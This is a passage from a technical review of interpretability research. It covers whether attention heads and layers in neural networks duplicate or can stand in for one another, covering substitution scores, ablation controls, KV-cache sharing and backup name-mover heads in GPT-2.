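*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) modifies language models by adding a dedicated component for copying tokens from the context. Induction heads were counted using repeated sequences of 128 random tokens and a cutoff of 0.3. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 of these heads. Outside the copying component, the modified models had four, and induction was usually concentrated in one of them. The modified models also copied better.

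One component can take over most of the copying that ordinary models spread over a dozen heads. Many of those heads may have been near-duplicates, or the new component may cover several kinds of copying that used to need separate heads. A test that uses almost only long prefixes can't distinguish these explanations. With one-token prefixes, GPT-2 small's head 5.1 would not pass the cutoff.

### Heads with several roles

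Kissane and colleagues inspected the top ten features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had features of exactly two kinds. The remaining 118 had a wider mixture. The researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks, counting every head outside the first group.

They confirmed this for one head by ablation. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and predicts the characters at the end of web addresses. They built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 increased the loss the most on both datasets.

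They regard the 90% as a lower bound, since ten features may miss a head's other roles. The figure also depends on what counts as one role, and a broader definition could lower it. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or setting of a text. The annotator counted it as having several roles because the topics are unrelated, but one could equally call it a general context head.

Heads with several roles make any single similarity score hard to interpret. If role $r$ is active on a share $p_r$ of the tokens, and two heads have similarity $s_r$ on those tokens, the usual average is

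$$s = \sum_r p_r\, s_r$$

Suppose two heads copy digits in exactly the same way ($s_r = 1$) but have nothing in common on web addresses ($s_r = 0$). Their overall similarity is 0.9 on a text where 90% of the relevant tokens are digits and 0.1 on one where 90% belong to web addresses, although the heads themselves are unchanged. Reporting $s_r$ for each role would show what neither overall score does, that the heads could share the job of copying digits but not the job of handling web addresses.

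Labels from earlier studies have the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which an earlier study had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 varied texts, the head gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Haklay and colleagues also had a language model run experiments on heads, describe each head's role in words, and group heads with similar descriptions. To check such groups, they measured the distance between two heads by how much a model's predictions changed when they swapped the heads' query-key weights and, separately, their output-value weights. Swapping heads with the same function should change the predictions little. On five tasks, the groups published by human experts had silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random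 groups. The language model's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The expert labels are clearly informative, but heads with the same label were only slightly closer to each other than to heads with other labels. The distance is also small between two heads that hardly affect the task, whatever their functions.

#### One role across several heads

Several heads can also share a role. In the two-layer model on which Kissane and colleagues checked their attribution, three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance of a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which", whereas a single head accounts for 94% of the variance of a feature that predicts "board" by induction.

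In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Pythia-160M, with about 6,000 very small heads instead of 12. Each small head writes in a single direction, and only 64 are active at any token. They aimed to give each small head one role, even where the original heads mix several.

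About a quarter of these small heads corresponded to a role that the original model spreads over more than one head. One of them performs induction only for the word "you", a function that the original model splits almost equally between two induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7. These two heads appear to do the same thing for "you" but may not for other words, so duplication could be a property of particular roles rather than of whole heads.

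### Profiles over the course of training

Heads can also be profiled by how they change during training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked how tightly the loss constrains the weights of each of 16 heads as a small two-layer model trained.

Consider all settings of one head's weights, near the trained ones, that change the loss by less than a tolerance $t$, with every other weight fixed. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of this region. The refined local learning coefficient describes how fast the region shrinks when we halve the tolerance:

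$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

For a single weight $w$ and a loss that rises as $w^2$, the region has length $2\sqrt{t}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the region shrinks more slowly and $\lambda = 1/4$. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing to $\lambda$. Changes of basis are such directions, so the arbitrary coordinates that complicate other comparisons of weights don't raise the coefficient. The researchers estimated the coefficient by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones, and they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

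They computed the coefficient throughout training and used k-means to group the heads by the shape of their curves. The groups matched the types they had identified separately by examining the heads' behaviour: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and heads that memorise common combinations of tokens. Heads with simple rules tended to have low coefficients, and heads that had memorised many combinations had high ones.

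The coefficient measures complexity, however, and two equally complex heads can do different things. This model's two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training. When the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of general text, 1.6 had a clearly higher coefficient. Consistent with this difference, ablating 1.6 did the most damage to the model's predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

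Head 1.7 also formed several thousand steps before head 1.6. To confirm this, the researchers ablated one head or the other and tracked how much better the model predicted tokens late in a text than early ones. Induction heads help produce this advantage, and it appeared at different stages of training depending on which head remained. A comparison at the final training step, on general text only, would not have shown either difference.

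#### Responses to changes in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, extended this approach from one number per head to a long profile. They make many small random changes to a head's weights and record two things each time: the model's average loss $L$ and its loss $\ell$ on one particular token in context. The head's susceptibility for that token is

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta L,\; \ell - L)$$

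where $\Delta L$ is the increase in average loss when only this head's weights change. After subtracting the head's mean over all tokens, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, because changes that harm the model in general also make this token less likely. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

Computing this for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets gives every head a profile. Principal component analysis of the profiles separated induction heads from heads that memorise combinations. But in the second layer, the first component explained 99.14% of the variance. With eight heads and standardised profiles, this implies that two heads' profiles typically correlate at about 0.99 in absolute value, so by correlation alone all eight heads would look like duplicates or exact opposites. Unless the types differ in sign, the differences between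 them must be in the remaining 1%, so one should remove the shared component before comparing heads. According to *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), the earlier evidence for the method came from very small language models.

#### Testing what a similar history means

Heads with similar training histories need a further check, because several functions can produce the same curve. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help resolve ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied, two heads in the same layer attended more strongly from the ambiguous word to the word before it as the model got better at telling the meanings apart.

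In these phrases, the informative word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a simple previous-token head would also attend to it. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted words between the two (as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere") and, in other sentences, used a verb instead of an adjective as the clue. The heads in the smallest model were very sensitive to these changes, while several heads in Pythia-410M still attended to the clue. Heads in the two models that look alike on the original phrases therefore follow different rules.

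### Response profiles in 17 models

Profiles based on the same stimuli also allow comparisons between models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, whose clustering method appeared earlier, uses sequences of seven words or symbols with a missing eighth. The sequences follow eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. For each pattern, the researchers averaged a head's attention to each of the seven positions, which gives the head a profile of 56 numbers.

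One study clustered the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs best matched human brain recordings from the same task. It found three clusters: nine "novelty" heads that attend to the element that occurs once, seven "repetition" heads that attend to repeated elements, and a third group of four. Clustering the top 20 heads in each model separately gave a novelty-like group in all 17 models and a repetition-like group in 13.

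*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* then uses the mean profiles of the two Llama clusters as templates and assigns a head to a template if their correlation is at least 0.5. On average, 46.7% of a model's heads matched the novelty template and 17.5% matched the repetition template. A match shows only loose similarity, because two heads that each correlate at 0.5 with a template can correlate at anything from −0.5 to 1 with each other. The profiles also cover only the heads' attention, not their outputs.

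Removing novelty heads reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Zero-ablating the 800 heads closest to the novelty template, almost a sixth of the model's heads, lowered Llama's accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads usually lowered it to below 50%. Removing repetition heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, by up to 11.2 percentage points on average across models.

The small effect of removing novelty heads doesn't show whether they are duplicates. They may contribute little to this task, and the researchers found a similarly small effect on several other tasks. But if Llama has an average share of novelty heads, about 1,600 remained, enough to compensate for the removed ones. A more informative test would remove nearly all of them and compare the result with removing the same number of random heads.

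### Different heads with a similar function

Sometimes a model uses different heads for what seems to be the same job. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models short stories about objects in boxes. Each story describes the contents of each box ("the peach is in Box 1"), then changes them ("Put the watch into Box 1"), and ends with a question about what a box contains. In CodeLlama-13B, they used path patching to find the heads that retrieve an object from the initial description and, separately, the heads that retrieve an object added later.

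Both sets divide into four groups, which work in sequence. Group D, in early layers, collects the position of the object. Groups C and B pass this information on, and group A, in later layers, attends to the object and promotes it as the answer. To compare the two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ of heads in each group, Tang and colleagues used the overlap coefficient:

$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{\min(|S_1|, |S_2|)}$$

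A fair number of the heads in groups A and B appeared in both cases, but very few of those in C and D did. By this measure, the model seems to use different early mechanisms for described objects and added ones.

Tang and colleagues then compared functions directly by patching heads from one case into the other, one group at a time, and checking how often the correct objects were among the model's top predictions. Accuracy was highest for group D, whose heads hardly overlap and are active at different places in the text. They concluded that the D heads serve a similar function in both cases, linking objects to boxes.

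The high accuracy after patching is more convincing because the heads had already passed a test of importance. Patching idle heads would also leave accuracy high, since replacing an idle head changes nothing. The model also passes on position information in the same format for described and added objects, which further supports the result. The directions in the residual stream that the researchers found to carry the position of described objects worked just as well for added objects, and vice versa.

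However, this result applies only to groups of heads. Tang and colleagues patched all the heads in a group together, so one group can replace the other even if no individual head in it matches a head in the other group.

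## Testing whether one head can stand in for another

The most direct way to test whether two heads are interchangeable is to put one in the other's place and measure how much the model's predictions change. The box-tracking experiment did this for groups of heads. The evidence so far suggests that individual heads don't have fixed duplicates. Another head can often partly replace a given head on one input, but the best substitute usually changes from input to input, and similarity scores hardly help to find it.

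### Four interventions

Let $c_i$ be the contribution of head $i$. Researchers use four interventions to test whether head $j$ can do its job:

- Deletion sets $c_i$ to zero (zero ablation).
- Compensation removes $c_i$ and multiplies $c_j$ by a factor $\alpha$, where $j$ is in the same layer.
- Replacement copies the weights of head $j$ over those of head $i$, so $j$'s weights run in both places.
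- Interchange swaps the weights of the two heads, so both still run, but in each other's place.

Replacement and interchange are mainly of interest for heads in different layers, or for whole layers, because they add little within one layer. Heads in the same layer read the same input, and later layers receive only the sum of their outputs. Replacing $i$ with $j$ therefore turns $c_i + c_j$ into $2c_j$, which is compensation with $\alpha = 2$. Interchange leaves the sum unchanged, however different the heads are.

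### Why replacement needs a deletion control

If replacing a head does little damage, the new head may perform the same function, or that function may hardly have mattered. Suppose a replacement causes a KL divergence of 0.004. If deleting the head also causes 0.004, the replacement is no better than deletion. If deletion causes 0.04, the replacement avoids 90% of the damage.

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) tested five pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. For each pair, Garcia overwrote one head at a time with the query, key, value and output weights of a head from the other layer. All 80 replacements gave a KL divergence below 0.005, and the average for each pair was between 0.001 and 0.0024. Garcia concluded that the similarity between these layers is uniform across their heads.

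The experiment has no deletion control, so it can't rule out that each of these heads matters little on its own. The paper also doesn't explain how it paired the heads. Its results give one head number for each pair of layers, so each head probably replaced the head with the same number in the other layer. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, this pairing would be essentially random. It is more plausible that a single head out of 384 has little effect than that all 16 heads happen to have a counterpart with the same number in a nearby layer.

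*Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models* (2024) has a different purpose, which is to save memory. It lets heads share query, key and value weights, and chooses the pairs by a matching score between weight matrices. In Baichuan2-7B, matching on the query and key weights alone was good enough. As with the shared values in CHAI, a failed replacement might only mean that the two heads use different coordinates.

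Garcia did measure the damage from deleting whole layers. Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium had the lowest replacement damage of the 276 layer pairs, with a KL divergence of 0.036.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.19 |
| Delete layer 4 | 20.26 |
| Replace layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 | 20.25 |
| Delete layer 5 | 20.17 |
| Replace layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 | 20.45 |

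Replacing layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 repairs about 1% of the damage from removing layer 4. Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raises perplexity by 1.26, more than the 0.98 from removing layer 5 altogether. So even in the pair that looks most replaceable, neither layer can stand in for the other. Replacing either layer does little damage mainly because removing it does little damage.

The same thing happens with more layers. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) replaced a stretch of middle layers in Llama2-7B with copies of the centre layer, without retraining. This did more harm than anything else they tried, and performance soon fell to chance. Skipping the same layers did much less harm, and running them in a random order did even less. The middle layers must therefore do different things, even though each can work with input from the others.

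Copies probably do so badly because they keep adding much the same update to the residual stream. A partly suitable substitute might help at a lower strength, which plain replacement doesn't allow.

### The substitution score

Chen and colleagues allow for different strengths and include the deletion control in their score, which they call Conditional Functional Substitutability. For one input, let $D_i$ be the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions without head $i$. Let $D_{i \to j}(\alpha)$ be the divergence when head $j$ compensates with the factor $\alpha$. The score is

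$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i \to j}(\alpha)}{D_i}$$

For example, if deletion causes a divergence of 0.010 and the best factor reduces it to 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means complete repair, and 0 means no rescaling of $j$ helps. With the best factor, the score can't be negative, because $\alpha = 1$ is the same as plain deletion. Chen and colleagues leave the score undefined if $D_i$ is 0.00001 or less. In the experiments for which they give details, they searched for the best factor between 0 and 3.

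They summarise the scores in two main ways. The best-substitute score takes each head's highest score over all candidates and averages it over heads and inputs:

$$O = \mathbb{E}_{x,i}\Big[\max_{j \neq i} S_{i \to j}(x)\Big]$$

Coverage is the share of heads in the smallest set that can represent all the others. Every head must either be in the set or have a substitute in it with a score of at least $\tau$. A coverage of 0.7 means 70% of the heads must stay.

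Both summaries use substitutes chosen separately for each input, and finding the best factor requires knowing what the intact model predicted. This information wouldn't be available with a permanent replacement. To see how much it matters, Chen and colleagues tested six heads in each of 12 layers of a vision model on 12 images.

| Substitute | Factor | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Not adapted to the image | 0.0015 |
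| Best for each image | Not adapted to the image | 0.1213 |
| Fixed | Best for each image | 0.2186 |
| Best for each image | Best for each image | 0.3701 |

A fixed substitute without adaptation repaired almost nothing. When the substitute was rescaled by the best factor for each image, even simple ways of choosing it, including at random, scored between 0.20 and 0.26. More than half of the top score therefore comes from rescaling, regardless of which head is used.

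The mean score may also understate how well the damage can be repaired. The average KL divergence fell by 67%, from 0.0115 to 0.0038, although the mean score was only 0.37. The mean score gives every head equal weight, including those whose deletion does little damage. The larger losses must have been easier to repair than the smaller ones.

### An approximation to the score

I have added a simple approximate formula for what the score measures, since Chen and colleagues don't derive one. It assumes that later layers respond linearly and that all changes are small.

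1. Treat each contribution as a column vector, and let the matrix $J$ describe how changes to the layer's output affect the final token scores. Deleting head $i$ changes the token scores by $-Jc_i$, and rescaling head $j$ changes them by $(\alpha - 1)Jc_j$.
2. For a small change $\delta$ in the token scores, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ and $p$ is the vector of the intact model's probabilities. This is half the variance of the changes, weighted by those probabilities.
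3. Define the downstream effect of head $i$ as $u_i = F^{1/2} J c_i$. Then

$$D_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|u_i\|^2, \qquad D_{i \to j}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|u_i - (\alpha - 1)\,u_j\|^2$$

4. The best factor is $\alpha = 1 + (u_i \cdot u_j)/\|u_j\|^2$. It leaves only the part of $u_i$ that is perpendicular to $u_j$, so

$$S_{i \to j} \approx \frac{(u_i \cdot u_j)^2}{\|u_i\|^2\,\|u_j\|^2} = \cos^2(u_i, u_j)$$

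The score is therefore roughly the squared cosine between the two heads' downstream effects. The cosine between their contributions can be very different. Suppose two heads write (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and later layers don't use the first coordinate. The contributions have a cosine of 0.99, but if the other two coordinates affect the predictions independently, the effects are perpendicular and the score is 0. Conversely, head A and the original head B from the first section make perpendicular contributions that can have the same effect, which would give a score of 1.

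Because the cosine is squared, heads with opposite effects also get a high score. If two heads cancel each other out and one is removed, the best response is to switch off the other. This restores the predictions, but the second head does not do what the first one did. The best factor is above 1 for heads that push in the same direction and below 1 for heads that push in opposite directions, so it would be useful to report it alongside the score.

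A high score can also result from there being few plausible answers. If the model is choosing between just two, only the difference between their logits matters. Each head's downstream effect is then a single number, so almost any head can compensate for any other when scaled by the right factor. The test is more demanding when it covers many predictions at once, because the same factor has to work for all of them.

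### Why similarity is a poor predictor

Chen and colleagues checked whether common measures could be used to find good substitutes. In the vision model, they used these measures to rank five candidates for each head on each image, and compared the results with the ranking by substitution score. They averaged the rank correlations over 861 cases.

| Measure used to rank candidates | Mean rank correlation with the score |
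|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.2386 |
| Attention-map similarity | 0.0175 |
| Contribution cosine | 0.0087 |
| Closeness of contributions | 0.0003 |
| Weight cosine | −0.0050 |
| Length of contribution | −0.0128 |

Taylor importance, which uses the gradient to estimate how much a small change in a head's strength would affect the loss, is the only measure clearly related to the score. The other five correlations are indistinguishable from zero. When five candidates are ranked at random, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 861 independent cases would have a standard error of about 0.017. The cases here come from only 12 images and aren't independent, so the true error is probably larger.

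The approximation explains why local similarity can fail, since none of these similarity measures accounts for what later layers do. But the test of the contribution cosine was also somewhat unfair, because it ranks a candidate with a cosine of −0.9 last, even though reducing that candidate's output may compensate very well. Ranking by the squared cosine would show whether contributions are uninformative or whether the sign is the problem. The weight cosine, as usual, depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

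Taylor importance helps even though it describes the candidate alone and not its relation to the lost head, possibly because the rescaling factor is limited. A head with a strong downstream effect needs little rescaling to compensate for another, while a weak one may need a factor well above 3. The length of the contribution doesn't help in the same way, which suggests that the strength of the effect after later layers is what matters.

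Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the score in DeiT-S, an image classifier. Networks given only forward-pass information, such as attention scores or contributions, reached rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, while those given gradients reached 0.47. The substitutes chosen with gradients repaired 26.4% of the damage, compared with 22.0% to 22.5% without them and 32.3% for the best possible choice. Gradients also helped in two other vision models and in BERT on two language tasks. The approximation predicts this, because gradients contain information about how later layers respond.

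### The best substitute changes with the input

In a further test, Chen and colleagues recorded which of five candidates was the best substitute for each of 72 heads on each of 32 images. For the median head, the most common choice was best on 10 images (31.25%), hardly more than the 29% or so expected if the best candidate were random on every image. On average, 4.97 of the five candidates were the best substitute for a given head on at least one image.

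The best substitute depends on the image, however. It stayed the same in 83.3% of cases after a mild change of colour and in 50.0% after a horizontal flip. Between different images it stayed the same in 16.7% of cases, no better than the 20% expected by chance, so knowing the best substitute for one image doesn't help to choose one for another. The full set of scores was a little more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.334 between different images.

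This fits the earlier evidence that many heads have several roles, and it is another problem for methods that keep one fixed representative per cluster.

The score also depends on direction, because $j$ may be a better substitute for $i$ than $i$ is for $j$. The median difference between the two directions was 0.0785, and a quarter of the differences were above 0.1767. In 3.94% of cases, the score was above 0.10 in one direction and zero or less in the other. These figures come from 5,760 comparisons, which matches 15 pairs among six heads in each of 12 layers, tested on 32 images. If that is how they were counted, the comparisons cover only 180 distinct pairs.

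Without a limit on the factor, the linear approximation gives the same score whichever head is replaced. A difference can come from nonlinearity in the later layers, from changes too large for the approximation, or from the limit itself. Suppose two heads have effects in the same direction, with strengths 4 and 1. If the weaker head is lost, the stronger one can replace it completely with a factor of 1.25. If the stronger head is lost, the weaker one needs a factor of 5. With a limit of 3, half of the lost effect is still missing, which leaves a quarter of the damage and gives a score of 0.75. The measured differences may therefore reflect the heads' strengths as much as their functions.

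### Substitutes in language models

Most of the results so far come from vision models, but Chen and colleagues also computed the score for four Qwen2.5 language models. They used 32 texts of 128 tokens and tested layers at about a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth.

| Qwen2.5 model | Best substitute | Better of two random candidates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
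| 3B | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 7B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

In the largest model, the best substitute repaired 44% of the damage on average, even though both the head and the factor were chosen to suit the particular text. The best-substitute score was lower in BERT models, between 0.01 and 0.18, and between 0.34 and 0.60 in vision transformers. BERT may score lower than the vision models partly because its scores cover eight masked words at once, which should be harder to repair with a single factor than the vision models' one prediction per image.

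Larger models usually have more heads per layer, so the best substitute is chosen from more candidates, which can raise its score. In Qwen2.5, the score for the better of two random candidates also rises, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the whole increase. The evidence from other models is less clear. Chen and colleagues trained three GPT-2-style models with the same number of parameters but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. The best-substitute scores were 0.20, 0.21 and 0.26, while the scores with two candidates were 0.14, 0.12 and 0.14. Here, having more candidates seems to explain most of the increase.

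Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use part of their added capacity for alternative ways of doing the same thing. The results are compatible with this, but the sample of 32 short texts is small, and the best substitute for a head varies so much between inputs that an average score can't identify particular duplicates.

### Removing several heads at once

A coverage of 0.70 doesn't mean that the other 30% of heads can be deleted together, because several deleted heads may depend on the same substitute, which can have only one factor at a time. In the linear approximation, suppose a substitute has the effect (1, 0) and two heads have the effects (1, 1) and (1, −1). The substitute can repair half of the damage from losing either head alone, so each head scores 0.5. If both are lost, their combined effect is (2, 0), and the substitute can repair all of the damage. If the two heads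 instead have the effects (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each still scores 0.5, but their combined effect is (0, 2), and the substitute can repair none of the damage from losing both.

Chen and colleagues therefore tested joint deletion. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer, they tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 heads on each of 448 images. That gives 220, 924 and 220 subsets per image, or 611,072 interventions in total. They deleted the other heads without rescaling the ones that remained, and chose the subset with the lowest KL divergence for each image. For comparison, they kept the heads with the highest Taylor importance.

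| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, Taylor importance | Same prediction, best subset | Same prediction, Taylor importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The best subset had a KL divergence 62% to 81% lower than the subset chosen by importance. Ranking heads one by one therefore misses much of how they work together.

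However, the result doesn't require any of the heads to be duplicates. In the linear approximation, the damage from deleting a set of heads is half the squared length of their summed effects. The best subset is then the one that deletes the heads whose effects come closest to cancelling out. With 924 subsets to choose from, some of these sums will probably be small even if no two heads are alike.

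The last layer may also matter little for these images. Keeping only three heads, chosen by importance, preserved the prediction on 93.8% of images. The paper doesn't report what happens when all 12 are deleted, which would be a useful control. Another would be to choose a single subset of heads for all the images.

Some of the advantage of choosing a subset of heads for each image remains without hindsight. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to choose the heads from the layer's input alone, and tested it on images it hadn't seen. Choosing heads this way gave a KL divergence 43% to 49% lower than choosing them by Taylor importance. The network can therefore predict to some extent which heads an image needs. This allows heads to be skipped on particular inputs, but doesn't show that any head is superfluous in general.

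### Replacement versus interchange of layers

Replacement and interchange can also disagree, as Garcia's comparison of whole layers shows. Garcia replaced each layer in a pair with a copy of the other, one at a time, and defined the replacement distance as the larger of the two resulting KL divergences. The interchange distance is the KL divergence after swapping the two layers.

In Qwen3-8B, Garcia tested 102 pairs of layers up to three positions apart. The lowest replacement distance was 0.171, while 18 pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10. Layers 25 and 26, for example, had a replacement distance of 0.334 and an interchange distance of 0.056. In Llama-3.1-8B, both distances were low for most neighbouring layers. Garcia also followed two Pythia models through training. The average gap between the two distances grew from about 0.03 to 0.26 in one model and 0.40 in the other.

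The reason for the gap is that interchange keeps both computations. Let two neighbouring layers add the updates $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ to the residual stream, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ describe how these updates respond to small changes in their input. In the normal order, the combined update is approximately

$$g_1 + g_2 + J_2\,g_1$$

Swapping the two layers changes their combined update from $g_1 + g_2 + J_2\,g_1$ to $g_1 + g_2 + J_1\,g_2$, a difference of $J_1\,g_2 - J_2\,g_1$. This difference is zero if neither layer responds to what the other adds, even if the two updates have nothing in common. By contrast, replacing layer 1 with a copy of layer 2 removes $g_1$ and adds $g_2$ again. A low interchange distance therefore shows that the order of the two layers matters little, but the layers may still do different things.

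Garcia then used the two distances to choose layers for deletion. Removing three layers from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 48.1% when the choice was based on replacement, and by 10.2% with the best choice based on interchange. That best choice was restricted to a region of similar layers. A more spread-out choice based on interchange raised perplexity by 15.3%, not much better than the 17.2% for a random choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 39.1% for replacement, 40.3% for interchange and 40.4% for a random choice. Interchange clearly did better than replacement in Qwen, but neither distance reliably predicts which layers can be removed.

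The results differ for individual pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement distance had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the damage from removing a layer, and the interchange distance had one of 0.62. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.48. For GPT-2 Medium, Garcia reports a weak correlation of −0.23 for replacement. In Qwen3-8B and Pythia-1.4B, then, replacement damage partly reflects how much the model depends on the layer, which is another reason to report deletion damage separately.

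### KVSharer and dissimilar caches

*KVSharer* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reduces memory use by letting some layers use the stored keys and values (the cache) of others. It even seems to show that dissimilar layers make better substitutes.

Their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on 30 Wikipedia sentences and average each layer's cache over the sentences.
2. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the averaged caches of every two layers, and rank the pairs from most to least distant.
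3. Go down the list and replace the later layer's cache in each pair with the earlier layer's.
4. Keep each replacement if the model's final vectors still have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original ones, and stop when enough layers share a cache.

Reversing the ranking to start with the most similar caches often roughly doubled perplexity. Another test compared the method with random sharing when a quarter of the layers used another layer's cache.

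| Model | Perplexity, full cache | Perplexity, KVSharer | Perplexity, random sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 6.62 | 9.39 | 21.29 |
| Llama2-13B | 5.99 | 9.11 | 51.41 |
| InternLM2-7B | 6.99 | 9.78 | 13.58 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5.67 | 7.05 | 18.50 |

KVSharer is clearly better than random sharing, but it still damages the models considerably. Perplexity rose by between 24% and 52%, although the models kept most of their benchmark performance.

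Dissimilarity itself probably isn't what helps. The coordinates of keys and values are arbitrary, so a large distance between two layers doesn't mean that they hold different information. *BellowsKV* (2026) finds that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' keys is close to zero, as it is between their values, even though the layers receive similar inputs. *VFold* (2026) also finds low cosine similarity between neighbouring caches, but high CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations.

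Distance may also reflect the size of the vectors. If two vectors $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, then $\|a - b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2$, so the most distant pairs are those with the longest vectors. If the averaged caches are nearly perpendicular, KVSharer's ranking mostly reflects which layers have large keys and values.

Another possible explanation is layer position. KVSharer always overwrites the later layer of a pair, because Yang and colleagues expected early layers to be more sensitive. If the least similar pairs tend to combine an early layer with a late one, the method will mostly overwrite late layers. Starting with similar pairs could overwrite more early layers. Comparing similar and dissimilar sources for the same overwritten layer would separate the effect of similarity from that of position.

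The experiment also lacks a deletion control. A layer that receives another layer's keys still uses queries trained to match its own, so its attention may no longer do anything useful. If switching off attention in the same layers raised perplexity by about as much, the borrowed caches would not be substitutes. Yang and colleagues were surprised that random sharing didn't destroy the models completely, and suggested that either the caches are redundant or keys and values matter less than expected.

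No one seems to have independently replicated the finding. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (2024) describes it alongside MiniCache, which merges the caches of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of a model because their vectors point in similar directions. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero similarities in *BellowsKV*, unless the models or the ways of measuring the angle differ.

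## Heads that take over when others are removed

In the previous section's tests, researchers rescaled the substitute head themselves, but a model sometimes compensates on its own. When researchers ablate a head, other components adjust their outputs, and the prediction hardly changes. This effect, called self-repair, is a problem for the similarity measures in the earlier sections because they compare heads in the intact model, where a potential replacement may be doing very little.

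### Name-movers and their backups

The best-known case comes from the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The name margin is the model's score (logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contribute most to the prediction at the final position. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name-mover heads. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and make the name-movers attend to it less. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their scores.

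When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now supported "Mary", and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name-mover heads. The list is somewhat arbitrary, since it includes every head that had an effect above 2% and no other known role. In the intact model, four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name-movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

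*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and slightly different prompts. It also measured each group's direct contribution, which is what the group's output adds to the margin without passing through later layers.

| | Intact model | Name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
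| Name margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the name-movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, although they had contributed 2.52. The eight backups offset 1.11 of the loss and the other 133 heads offset 1.17, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads.

### Interaction effects

To find heads that cover for each other, one can remove them separately and together. Let $D(a)$ be the damage from removing head $a$, and $D(a, b)$ the damage from removing both $a$ and $b$. Their pairwise interaction is

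$$I(a, b) = D(a, b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

Suppose a main head adds 2 to the margin, and a backup adds 0.2 while the main head is present and 1.8 once it is gone. The intact margin is 2.2. Removing the main head leaves 1.8, removing the backup leaves 2, and removing both leaves 0. The damage is therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 2.2 respectively, and the interaction is 2.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.6, which equals the increase in the backup's contribution from 0.2 to 1.8.

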